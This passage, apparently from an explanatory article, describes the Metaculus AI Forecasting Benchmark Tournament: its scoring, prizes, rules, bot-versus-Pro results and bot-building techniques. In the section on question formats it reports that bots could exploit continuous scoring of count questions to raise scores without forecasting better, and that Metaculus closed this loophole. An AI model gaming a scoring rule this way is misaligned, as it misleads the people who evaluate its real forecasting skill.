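# The Metaculus AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament: AI bots against human forecasters

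## What is the tournament and how is it run?

The Metaculus AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament is a recurring contest in which computer programs (bots) forecast real events for prize money. Each bot uses one or more large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to research a question, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a certain date, and then submits a probability without human help. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform and public benefit corporation, has run the contest since July 2024. On some questions, it also compares the best bots with ten of its strongest human forecasters, called Pro Forecasters or Pros. The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that they also came out ahead in Spring and Summer 2026, but by margins too small to rule out chance.

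When Metaculus began to test AI, it already had a supply of questions and a record of human forecasts to compare the bots against. Over 12 years its users have made more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions, according to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. Metaculus combines the forecasts on each question into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

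### Purpose and organisers

When Metaculus announced the series, it gave two main reasons for testing AI this way. The first was that many Metaculus questions require several steps of reasoning. A forecaster has to find the relevant facts, think through how a situation might develop and decide how sure to be. The second was that a model can't cheat by memorising the answers, because they depend on future events, such as next quarter's petrol price. If the answers to an ordinary exam are in the text a model learned from, a good mark may only reflect memory. In 2024 Metaculus believed that AI forecasts were much less accurate than human ones and that the gap was closing, but it did not know how fast.

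The first season opened on 8 July 2024, and each of the first four lasted three months. In July 2025 Metaculus published a plan for another year, and seasons now last about four months, starting in January, May and September. The tournament was first called the AI Forecasting Benchmark, or AI Benchmarking for short, and since February 2026 it has been part of FutureEval, Metaculus' project for measuring AI forecasting. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the project's two other parts, a leaderboard of AI models that all use the same fixed prompt and the human forecasts that serve as a baseline.

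Metaculus both runs the contest and analyses the results. It selects the questions and the Pros, decides the outcomes and enters its own bots. Staff members who sign as Tom_Metaculus and sandman wrote up the first two seasons, according to Metaculus' list of posts. Ben Wilson and John Bash analysed the third, and Wilson has written up the main results since, including in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). Metaculus shares data with outside researchers on request and publishes the code of its own bots.

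The tournament has grown quickly. Wilson and Bash counted 34 bot makers in early 2025. The tournament had 173 bots in Spring 2026, 111 of them from outside Metaculus, and 274 in Summer 2026.

### From question to forecast

In the first season, questions came from the Quarterly Cup (a forecasting contest for humans), the site's ordinary question feed, reworked versions of existing questions, and easily checked statistics such as the US economic series in the FRED database. The mix is similar now. For Summer 2026, Metaculus planned 300 to 500 questions, some written for the tournament and the rest from the main site. Each question has a title, a paragraph of background, the criteria for deciding the answer, and fine print for edge cases.

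All questions in 2024 were binary, meaning that the answer was Yes or No. Numeric and multiple-choice questions joined them in the first quarter of 2025. Metaculus' analysis of Spring 2026 has a real example of each:

- **Binary:** Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026? The answer was Yes.
- **Numeric:** What will be the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026? It was $4.103 a gallon.
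- **Multiple choice:** Where will March 2026 rank among the warmest Marches on record? The options were first, second to third, fourth to tenth, and lower. The second option was right.

Bots answer a binary question with a single probability, a multiple-choice question with a probability for each option, and a numeric question with a probability distribution over the range of possible values. In Spring 2026, 56% of the questions were binary, 31% numeric and 13% multiple choice. About two-thirds of the binary questions resolved No, which is close to the usual rate on Metaculus.

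Bots can exploit some numeric questions to raise their scores without forecasting any better. Suppose a question asks how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, but the scoring treats the answer as continuous. A bot can then concentrate its probability on the whole numbers and leave none in between, which is hard for humans because they draw their curves on a screen. Metaculus converts such questions to a discrete type when it finds them, so that this no longer gives an advantage. Before Spring 2026, it also lowered the maximum probability a bot may put in one narrow slice of the range, from 0.59 to 0.2, the limit that already applied to humans.

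Opening times have changed more than anything else in the design. In the first season, 5 to 10 questions opened each day at 10:30 a.m. US Eastern time and stayed open for 24 hours, long enough for a person to read a bot's answer and intervene. In *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, the user christian (2025) announced on Metaculus' behalf that questions in early 2025 would open at random times, up to ten at once, and that some would stay open for only one or two hours. By Spring 2026, a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and stayed open for an hour and a half, which made it impractical for one person to check every forecast by hand.

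Bots also cannot simply copy the humans they compete with. From the first season, Metaculus hid the Community Prediction on open tournament questions, and the Pros, who answer about 100 of the questions each season, do so in a private tournament. The first season's rules did, however, let a bot use anything that human forecasters can generally access, including public forecasts of the same event on other platforms or elsewhere on Metaculus. A bot can therefore score well partly by finding a good forecast that someone else has made.

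The bot uses the Metaculus API, which lets programs exchange data with the site, to submit its forecast and a comment explaining its reasoning. In the first season, these comments were private until the question closed and then became public. Metaculus does not grade the comments, but a forecast without one does not count. Only the forecast in place when the question closes is scored, so a bot can forecast just once per question.

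After the event, Metaculus makes the final decision on how a question resolves. It annuls questions that turn out to have no clear answer or some other fault. In Spring 2026, it annulled 30 of 327 questions.

### The peer score

Scoring starts from the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A probability of 100% scores ln(1), which is 0, and any lower probability scores a negative number. Under this rule, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die, where the chance of a six is about 17%. If the score were just the probability given to the outcome, a forecaster who said 5% would average 0.80 and one who said 17% only 0.72, so exaggerating would raise the score. With logarithms, the averages are −0.54 and −0.45, so the honest forecaster scores higher.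 The rule also penalizes overconfidence heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the forecast is right and subtracts 2.3 if it is wrong.

The tournament then compares each bot with the others on the same question. Metaculus defines the peer score as

Peer score = 100 × average of (ln *p* − ln *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the bot gave to the outcome that occurred, *q* is another bot's probability for the same outcome, and the average runs over all the other bots. On numeric questions the height of the probability curve at the true value takes the place of *p* and *q*. The tournament's version is the *spot* peer score, so called because it considers a single moment, the close of the question, where the ordinary peer score averages over the whole time that a question is open.

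Suppose that three bots forecast an event and the event happens:

| Bot | Forecast | ln *p* | Differences from the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −0.223 | +0.288 and +0.693 | +49 |
| B | 60% | −0.511 | −0.288 and +0.405 | +6 |
| C | 40% | −0.916 | −0.693 and −0.405 | −55 |

The scores always sum to zero because every difference appears twice with opposite signs. If the event had not happened, A would have scored about −90, B +14 and C +75. A could lose nearly twice as much as it could gain, which is reasonable for a bot that gave the event an 80% chance.

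Scoring bots against each other counts hard and easy questions fairly. When every bot gives 99.9% to something obvious, they all score 0. But a peer score means little outside its own season, because a bot that stays just as good will score lower next time if its competitors improve.

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores, with 0 for any question a bot missed. It uses the sum because a high average over a few questions can be due to luck. In Spring 2026, futuresearch answered only 51 questions and winstonBot 137. Both would have been in the top five by average score, but they finished 41st and 21st. Using the sum gives bot makers a reason to answer every question, and more answers make the estimate of a bot's skill more precise. It also means that reliability counts along with accuracy. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points that season and finished fifth, one place behind manticAI,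 which averaged 16.0 over more questions.

Metaculus can give less weight to questions that are likely to resolve the same way for the same reason, so that one piece of news does not decide the ranking. The weights made little difference in Spring 2026. Without them, the top ten would have been the same bots, with eighth and tenth place swapped.

### Prizes

In its first year, the series offered four prize pools of $30,000 each. Each season now has a $50,000 prize pool, and a smaller contest, MiniBench, pays $1,000 every two weeks, for a total of about $175,000 a year.

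Each bot's share of the pool is proportional to the square of its summed score. Bots with a negative sum get nothing. The results for Q4 2024 give an idea of how steep this is. Metaculus announced these payouts from the $30,000 pool:

| Place | Bot | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pgodzinai | $9,658 |
| 2 | MWG | $4,477 |
| 3 | GreeneiBot2 | $3,930 |
| 4 | manticAI | $3,410 |
| 5 | histerio | $3,312 |

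pgodzinai's first prize was 2.16 times MWG's second prize. Since prizes are proportional to the square of the score, pgodzinai's total score must have been about 1.47 times MWG's. The five bots together took about 83% of the prize pool.

Metaculus divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's peer score, a rule it chose for all its tournaments before the bot series existed. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that prizes in proportion to the scores themselves would have spread the money too thinly, and that the main alternative, an exponential formula, either did the same or harshly penalized late entrants. In Metaculus' past tournaments, squaring would have given the best forecaster 21% of the pool on average and the top ten 73%. Someone who joins halfway through and does as well on the remaining questions as a forecaster who was there from the start gets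 half the points and a quarter of the prize. Easy questions on which everyone agrees don't change how the pool is divided.

Metaculus' own baseline bots, the Metac Bots, are ranked but cannot win money. One of them, metac-o1, came first in Q1 2025. The highest-ranked prizewinner placed third on Metaculus' leaderboard with 2,055.2 points and received $7,685.18. That quarter's ten prizes add up to the full $30,000, so ineligible bots' points evidently do not reduce the other bots' prizes. Since mid-2025, Metaculus has not paid prizes below $50 and has given that money to higher scorers instead.

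Metaculus had stopped releasing new questions for Spring 2026 by the end of April, and the last of them could take until 31 May to resolve. Metaculus aimed to pay the winners in June or July, after checking them.

### Rules for bot makers

Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* lists "No human in the loop" first among its basic rules. Metaculus explained in the first season that the maker's own opinion on a question must not influence the bot's forecast, and that nobody may paste in forecasts by hand, although a person may start the program each day. Makers may improve their bots during a season and test them on closed questions. They may not preview a bot's answer to an open question and then adjust the bot, because that would let human judgement influence the forecast indirectly.

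Only one bot per user is eligible for prizes. Makers must be willing to share their code or a description of how the bot works, and to let a Metaculus employee inspect the code. The description option is meant to let companies enter without publishing their methods. Outsiders can't easily tell how well makers follow the central rule. The short opening times and the inspections make cheating harder, but changes a maker makes in private leave little evidence.

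Metaculus (2025) requires entrants in its competitions to be at least 13 years old. Its employees and members of their households cannot take part, and people in countries under US sanctions can compete but not receive money.

Bot makers must also complete a survey about how their bots work. Until Fall 2025, only prize winners had to answer it. Metaculus then required it of all participants, and anyone who skips it is ineligible for prizes the following season. Even so, 29 of the 39 developers who answered for Fall 2025 were prize winners, so the responses describe successful bots better than the rest. For Spring 2026, Metaculus received 58 responses, ten of them from people who had entered only MiniBench.

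### Getting started, and who pays

Newcomers can build their bots from a template. The first template, in 2024, was a notebook of code that ran in a web browser. It fetched recent news through the search service Perplexity, put it and the question text into a single prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and submitted the answer. The prompt had to include the date, which was not otherwise available to the model. According to a video that comes with the current template, a bot can be working in 30 minutes. The maker creates a bot account, copies an access token into the template and runs the program. Bots can enter at any point in a season, and late entrants start with 0 points, in the middle of the leaderboard.

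Running a bot on hundreds of questions costs money, because AI companies charge for each use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic began donating credits within ten days of the first season's start, and Google has since joined them. AskNews, a news search service, gives participants free searches, which they have to renew each season. It has been involved since the first season, and Robert Caulk, who wrote an AskNews template for that season, also entered a bot. The donations let students and hobbyists compete with companies, but they may also lead people to choose the models they can use for free. For Summer 2026, Metaculus expected to ask bot makers to use fewer OpenAI credits, which had been running out faster than the others.

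### MiniBench

Bot makers can test a change faster in MiniBench, the two-week contest, than in a full season. MiniBench has about 60 questions, which software both writes and resolves. The questions draw on public data such as FRED, Google Trends and stock prices, so a typical one can be resolved without anyone reading the news and making a judgement.

Bot makers use MiniBench to catch bugs before a season starts and to compare versions of a bot during it. Metaculus also hopes the contest will help it spot strong new models sooner, and recommends it to beginners as a first test. Metaculus expects the results to be somewhat noisier than those of the main tournament because of the automation. Luck can also affect the results considerably, since there are only 60 questions. Makers who want to compare their bots with people can enter them in the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular contest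 for humans, but bots can't win prize money there.

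## How far behind the Pros are the bots?

In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots trailed the Pros by 20 points per question. By Summer 2026, they trailed by about a quarter of a point. The meaning of those points depends on how Metaculus sets up the comparison.

### How the comparison works

Metaculus chooses its Pros for an excellent forecasting record on the site and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. It pays them so that every question they share with the bots gets enough human attention. The Pros had one to three days per question in 2024, two days in Q2 2025 and three in Spring 2026. They can see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions in comments. They also use language models, as Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes, so the bots are being compared with a team of people who have AI tools.

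The bots work separately and have much less time than the Pros, but they forecast later. In Spring 2026, the Pros had three days to forecast and the bots had only the last hour and a half of that period, so the bots' news was at least as recent as the Pros'. Metaculus drew the shared questions at random from each week's upcoming bot questions, with some adjustments to spread out the Pros' work.

With so many bots in the tournament, a few could beat the Pros on 100 questions by luck. Metaculus compared this to tossing 100 fair coins five times each. About three will land heads every time, but that doesn't mean they are biased. Something similar happened in September 2024, with about half of the first season's results in, when a simple Metaculus bot had the best score of any bot against the Pros but ranked only 40th among the bots. By the end of the season, Metaculus found the Pros ahead of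 all 34 bots that had answered more than half of the shared questions.

Metaculus therefore relies on a single comparison between two teams, and it picks the bot team using questions outside that comparison. In Spring 2026, Metaculus set aside the 100 questions it had given the Pros, ranked the bots by total spot peer score on the remaining 227, and took the top ten, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. Cassi and jonahSingerbot finished in the tournament's overall top ten but missed the team, while laertes and nostreambot made it.

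Metaculus combines the forecasts of each team's members into one. For binary questions, it takes the median. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 100%. For numeric questions, it averages the members' probability distributions. If a bot misses a question, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the team's other bots.

The 2024 comparisons worked somewhat differently. Metaculus tried several team sizes on the bot-only questions and kept the one with the most accurate median forecast. The team had nine bots in Q3 but only one, pgodzinai, in Q4. The shared questions in Q4 were also a little harder than the bot-only ones, because Metaculus chose questions whose outcomes seemed less certain. Metaculus gave linked questions less weight. Each question in a group of *N* counted for log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so three linked questions together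 counted as 1.5. Wilson and Bash introduced the simpler top-ten rule in Q1 2025, before they knew the results.

### The head-to-head score

The head-to-head score is a peer score with only two participants. For a question that resolves Yes,

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the question resolves No, the score uses the teams' probabilities of No instead. A negative score means the bots did worse than the Pros.

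In Q4 2024, one question was whether Nvidia would have the largest market value in the world at the end of the year. pgodzinai forecast 3% and the Pros forecast 72%. The answer was No, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.97/0.28) = +124, one of its best results of the season. But the bot was lucky, because its comments put Nvidia's market value at $1.2 trillion when the true figure was $3.6 trillion. If Nvidia had finished first, the bot would have scored 100 × ln(0.03/0.72) = −318. The two outcomes differ by 442 points, enough to move the average of 96 questions by 4.6.

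If every event had exactly a 50% chance, a forecaster who said 42% or 58% at random would average −1.3 against one who always said 50%. A forecaster who said 30% or 70% at random would average −8.7, and one who said 21% or 79% would average about −20. These averages are close to the bots' actual scores in Spring 2026, Q4 2024 and Q2 2025, respectively.

### Results by season

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Shared questions |
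|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 113 (weighted) |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 96 (weighted) |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 96 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 93 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | – |

The 95% interval is roughly the range of true average gaps that fit the results. The Pros' lead is statistically significant where the whole interval is below zero, as in Q3 2024 and both 2025 seasons. For Summer 2026, Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart about 94% of the time. The approximate interval in the table is calculated from that p-value.

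Bots also competed in Fall 2025, but Metaculus lists no comparison with the Pros for that season and gives no reason. The bots caught up sometime between mid-2025 and early 2026, and without that comparison it is hard to say whether they did so gradually or all at once.

The bots' improvement since 2025 is too large to be explained by chance, because the Spring 2026 interval does not overlap with either 2025 interval. Their gain on the Pros since 2024 is less certain, because the 2024 intervals do overlap with the Spring 2026 one, and the question types and team rules have changed since then. Wilson found no significant change between Spring and Summer 2026 (p = 0.784).

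### Why there was no trend at first

The bots' scores were lower in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, even though language models were improving. One possible reason is that Metaculus had added new question types. In Q1 2025, Wilson and Bash found that the bot team scored −37.5 on multiple-choice questions, against −9.8 on binary and −8.7 on numeric ones. Multiple-choice questions made up a quarter of the shared questions but accounted for more than half of the points the bots lost. The bots' binary score was about the same as in 2024, when all the questions were binary. This explanation fits Q1 well but Q2 less well, because the binary score fell to −14.8 in Q2.

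The Pros may also have improved. By Q2 2025 they had practised together for a year and had better AI tools. They told Metaculus that learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's forecasting patterns had helped more than the tools.

Some evidence suggests that the bots were improving at the same time. Metaculus kept entering a bot that ran on GPT-4o, and it fell from 4th of 55 bots in Q3 2024 to 17th of 44, then 44th of 45, and finally 82nd of 96. If that bot stayed equally good, the others must have overtaken it. But Metaculus changed the bot's news source and prompt over that period, and a similar bot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up and down the rankings much more erratically.

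The bots' true score may also not have changed. Metaculus noted that the intervals were so wide that it could have been −15 in all four seasons.

In the title of its Q4 2024 results, Metaculus said that bots were closing the gap. Two readers objected, saying the summary should give the size of the difference instead of its statistical significance. One of them had at first taken "not statistically significant" to mean that the bots were almost as good as the Pros, then realised that a study with a single question could also have found no statistically significant difference. This reader also doubted that the results supported the title. Metaculus agreed that the title was a bit dramatic but still found a score of −8.9 impressive. The measured gap grew in the next two seasons.

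### What the bots got wrong

In Q3 2024 the bots overestimated how likely events were. When the bot team gave an event a 29% chance, it happened only 12% of the time, according to Metaculus. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and the Pros were reasonably well calibrated. On the fifth of questions where they gave the highest probabilities, their forecasts averaged 83%, and 72% of the events happened. Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair, because a bot maker can, for example, lower every 30% forecast to 20%. By Q4, the bot pgodzinai was already well calibrated.

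Besides being well calibrated, a useful forecaster must discriminate, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. If a third of all questions resolve Yes, someone who says 33% every time is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about any particular question. In Q3 2024, the bot team's forecasts averaged 21 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, while the Pros' averaged 36 points higher. In Q4, the difference was 26 points for the bot pgodzinai and 44 for the Pros. The Pros were more willing to move away from 50%. Their lowest fifth of forecasts that quarter averaged 2% and their highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for pgodzinai.

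The bots also gave inconsistent answers to linked questions. For example, Metaculus asked for the chance that all cryptocurrencies together would be worth more than $1.5 trillion on a certain date, the chance that they would be worth more than $2 trillion, and the chance that their value would fall between the two. The last two answers should add up to the first. On questions like these, the bot team's answers added up to 1.24 times the first on average, which would mean a total of 62% when the first answer was 50%. Most individual bots did considerably worse. The Pros' ratio was 1.02.

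Some forecasts failed because of factual errors. Metaculus describes a bot that gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would stop being the Democratic candidate for US vice president by 1 October 2024. The bot misread the question and lacked the information that Walz was already the candidate. Metaculus thought its own bots made more factual errors than reasoning errors.

Since 2025, Metaculus' season reports have compared the teams by type of question. The number of questions is in brackets:

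| Season | Binary | Multiple choice | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −37.5 (24) | −8.7 (20) |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −32.9 (17) | −23.2 (21) |
| Spring 2026 | −2.51 (63) | −5.02 (9) | +3.47 (21) |

All three scores improved between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026. The shared questions included fewer multiple-choice ones in Spring 2026, but that explains almost none of the overall gain, because the Spring scores would still average about −1.6 with the Q2 2025 mix of question types. The samples are too small to conclude that bots are now better than Pros at numeric questions. Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots aren't penalized for their very worst ones.

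### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

The Spring 2026 results are consistent with anything from a true Pro lead of almost 5 points per question to a bot lead of more than 2. Metaculus warns readers not to mistake this for a tie. If the two teams were equally good, the Pros would have led by at least 1.25 points about a quarter of the time (one-sided p = 0.247).

The size of the sample limits what one season can show. The Spring interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average, which over 99 questions implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points at the usual 5% significance level, Metaculus would need about

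(1.96 + 0.84)² × 18.15² / 1.25² ≈ 1,650

shared questions. At 100 per season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, and the bots would change many times before the end. With 99 questions, the smallest gap that Metaculus could detect with the same reliability is about 5 points.

Even these figures may be optimistic. The p-value for Summer 2026 implies a standard deviation of about 32 points if the teams again shared about 100 questions. With that much variation, detecting a gap of 1.25 would take around 5,000 questions.

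The Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions in Spring 2026, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the Pros' average lead was only 1.25. A bolder forecaster can win more often without being more accurate. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 80%. The second will win by 13 points 70% of the time and lose by 41 points 30% of the time, for an average loss of about 3 points.

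### Level teams, stronger individual Pros

Metaculus also ranks individual Pros and bots on the shared questions. All ten Pros finished above every bot in Q1 and Q2 2025. Nine did in Spring 2026, when GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas narrowly beat the tenth. In Summer 2026, only four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

The teams can tie even when each Pro is better than each bot, because combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors. Suppose two events both happen. One bot had given the first a 90% chance and the second a 50% chance, and another bot had done the opposite. Two Pros had each given both events a 70% chance. Each Pro beats each bot by about 4 points per question on average, but the bots' combined forecast is also 70% for both events, so the teams tie.

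Something similar probably happened in Spring 2026. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros may have less to gain from combining their forecasts, since they have already read each other's comments and can adjust their forecasts before the question closes.

The individual ranking also makes the Pros look a little further ahead than they were, because it uses total points and bots miss more questions. In Spring 2026, Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 shared questions and came 15th. Its average of 23.2 points per question would have put it fifth, ahead of six of the Pros. Metaculus gives this ranking less weight than the team comparison because there are so many competitors.

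Adding more bots to the team helps only up to a point. In Spring 2026, Metaculus found little difference between teams of two and teams of ten, but accuracy fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros in Summer 2026; the team of the top ten scored −0.26.

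## What makes one bot better than another?

Two bots that use the same language model can finish far apart because their makers built different scaffolding. Scaffolding is everything outside the model, such as searches, prompts, repeated runs and corrections to the final forecast. Metaculus' own Metac Bots keep most of the scaffolding constant, so they are a good way to compare models.

### One bot, many models

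In Spring 2026 Metaculus entered 65 Metac Bots. Each one searches the internet, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, runs that prompt five times and submits a combination of the five forecasts. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview, then supplies the question, the rules for resolving it, a news summary and the date. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down:

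1. how much time is left until the outcome is known
2. what the outcome would be if nothing changed
3. a scenario that leads to No
4. a scenario that leads to Yes

The prompt adds that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since the world changes slowly most of the time.

Metaculus then ranked the Metac Bots against each other, so a score of 0 is average for this group. These were the top eight, with "high" marking a high reasoning effort:

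| Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (high) | 8.94 | 6.35 to 11.53 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 8.62 | 5.12 to 12.11 |
| o3 | 8.46 | 5.18 to 11.74 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (reasoning) | 7.22 | 3.84 to 10.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (high) | 6.93 | 2.83 to 11.03 |
| GPT-4.1 (optimized prompt) | 6.84 | 3.10 to 10.57 |
| o4-mini (high) | 6.61 | 2.52 to 10.70 |

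GPT-5.1's lead could be due to chance, since its interval overlaps even that of the twelfth-placed model, DeepSeek V3.1, which averaged 5.89. The shared prompt may also suit some models better than others, although Metaculus has found that prompts matter less for stronger models.

Reasoning effort made a clearer difference. A model set to a higher effort works through more intermediate steps before it answers. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a higher-effort version, and the higher-effort version scored higher in all eight cases. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 points at high effort and 4.6 in its standard version. If effort made no difference, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. The true chance is somewhat higher, because all the bots answered the same questions and a few unusual outcomes could have favoured the same side every time.

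### From models to scaffolding

Until mid-2025, a simple bot with a strong new model could finish near the top of the tournament. The best Metac Bot came 4th in Q3 2024, 6th in Q4 2024, 1st in Q1 2025 and 2nd in Q2 2025. Wilson and Bash noted that models that did best on ordinary AI benchmarks also tended to forecast best. The best plain Metac Bot then dropped to 14th of 134 in Fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in Spring 2026. Spring 2026 was the first season without any Metac Bot in the top ten.

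An old model falls behind much faster. The GPT-4o bot dropped from 4th place to 82nd in a year. Ranks are an imperfect measure of progress, because they depend on who enters (more than a third of the Spring 2026 field were Metaculus' own bots) and don't show how far apart the bots are. The GPT-4o bot may also have become less accurate. Metaculus cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle, in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions declined by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Access to current news should reduce this decline, but probably doesn't eliminate it.

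The best Metac Bot placed just outside the top 10% of the field in both Fall 2025 and Spring 2026, so the change seems to have come between Q2 and Fall 2025. By then, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus' survey were using a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Using a good model no longer distinguished a bot from most others, and Metaculus concluded that scaffolding now made a much larger difference. The result of one modified Metac Bot slightly supports this. It used agentic search, in which the model decides what to look up next based on what it has found, and it came 10th in Fall 2025, four places above the best unmodified Metac Bot.

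### Is good scaffolding worth nine months?

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves a bot's score about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In Fall 2025 the top five scaffolded bots beat their plain baseline by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were improving by about 0.9 points per month. Dividing the bots' lead by that monthly improvement gives a range of 5.6 to 12.2 months.

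Peer scores can be compared between bots that answer the same questions, because the difference between their scores hardly depends on who else is competing. But the top five of 134 bots will have had some luck as well as good scaffolding, which inflates the estimate of how much scaffolding helps. The baseline also uses a search and five runs, so the comparison is between elaborate and basic scaffolding. A model without a search or repeated runs would presumably be further behind.

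The monthly rate is less reliable. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about eight months after o3, so at 0.9 points per month it should have been about 7 points better. In Spring 2026, the high-effort version of GPT-5.2 led o3 by only 0.16 points. One pair of models can't refute a trend based on many, but it does show that converting points into months is imprecise. By the same conversion, GPT-5.1's gain from higher reasoning effort would equal seven and a half months of progress.

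*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) similarly puts ordinary models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A lead of six months to a year therefore seems plausible for the best bots, but not for the typical one. In Spring 2026, 94 of the 111 outside bots finished below the best Metac Bot. Some of them had weaker models or missed many questions, but many makers evidently gained little from their extra work.

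### Who competes, and how three winners worked

Hobbyists remain competitive with companies. According to Metaculus, seven of the top ten bot makers in Spring 2026 were hobbyists, including two of the top three. GreeneiBot2 won with an average of 18.9 points, followed by Preseen-Atlas, from the forecasting start-up Preseen, with 18.3 and SynapseSeer with 16.9. Preseen's competitor Mantic came fourth, and a second Preseen bot came fifth. None of the top ten was clearly better than the others, since their averages ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 and a typical uncertainty interval was about 8.5 points wide.

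Still, some makers seem to be consistently good. GreeneiBot2, manticAI and pgodzinai were all in the top five in Q4 2024 and the top ten in Spring 2026, although the available models had changed completely in between. Some of the same names were also doing well against people in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that laertes was leading on 20 August, with cassi fourth and manticAI fifth.

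pgodzinai, the winner in Q4 2024, forecast linked questions together, which helps to avoid inconsistent answers like the ones other bots gave about the total value of cryptocurrencies. A bot that treats each question as a separate task has no way to check its answers against each other.

Panshul42 won Q2 2025 with a bot whose code is public. The bot prepared two separate reports before forecasting. One covered the outside view, or how often events of this kind happen (the base rate), and the other covered the inside view, or the details of the particular case. For a question about a stock market listing, the first report might cover how often companies file within three months of the earliest rumours, and the second might cover the company's latest statements. Keeping the reports separate makes the bot less likely to neglect the base rate because of a vivid news story.

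GreeneiBot2 relied on much more research. Its maker describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The bot collects the open questions and starts several kinds of research in parallel.
2. It gets news and longer research reports from AskNews and Perplexity, and runs a further search with GPT-5.
3. Other components open the links in the resolution criteria, take screenshots of the pages and have a model read them.
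4. Language models make several forecasts. For numeric questions, the bot builds a full probability curve, with spikes at particular values where needed.
5. The bot checks that the forecasts meet the platform's rules and combines them.

Metaculus repeats this description but doesn't claim that any part of it explains the bot's success. The third step does at least address a common weakness, because a news search often won't find the page that will settle a question. The bot also missed only 9 of the 297 scored questions.

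### Which techniques help?

**Search.** Metaculus gave eleven Metac Bots the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but different search setups. The bot with Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 points and the one with AskNews 3.23, which is no real difference. AskNews beat eight other setups, including no search at all, but its confidence interval was clear of only three of them, so one season was too short to show convincingly that searching helps. Metaculus cites stronger evidence from a live test of the AIA Forecaster, a system developed outside the tournament. Without search, its Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) was 3.6 times as high. No single search provider was consistently best over the tournament's three seasons.

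**Combining forecasts.** In Fall 2025, 86% of the prize winners combined several forecasts. This works best when the forecasts have different errors, which is why nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in Spring 2026, includes Grok alongside models that resemble each other more. In the Spring survey, bots that combined forecasts did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.19), but I would not read much into that.

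The template already combines several forecasts. A maker whose bot doesn't do this has usually chosen to change the template, and may differ from the other makers in other ways too.

**Recalibration.** A bot maker can correct systematic errors with Platt scaling, which turns a probability *p* into a new one, *p*′:

ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The maker chooses *a* and *b* to fit questions that have already resolved. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 89% and one of 30% becomes 22%. With *b* below 1, forecasts move towards 50%. When Metaculus applied this adjustment to bot forecasts from the first half of 2025, the Brier score improved by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. These gains are statistically significant but small, given that always answering 50% on a binary question scores 0.25. Pushing forecasts away from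 50% without good evidence may well backfire. In Spring 2026, bots that used a formula to push forecasts away from 50% tended to score lower (correlation −0.30, p = 0.055).

Some bots cap their forecasts at fixed limits, such as 2% and 98%. Lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 98% reduces the score by 1.9 points if the event happens and raises it by 300 if it doesn't, so the cap improves the average score if more than about one in 160 such forecasts is wrong. A bot that sometimes misreads questions can easily be wrong that often.

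Metaculus' surveys give mixed support to these and other habits. The table shows how strongly each one went with a higher score, on a scale from −1 to +1:

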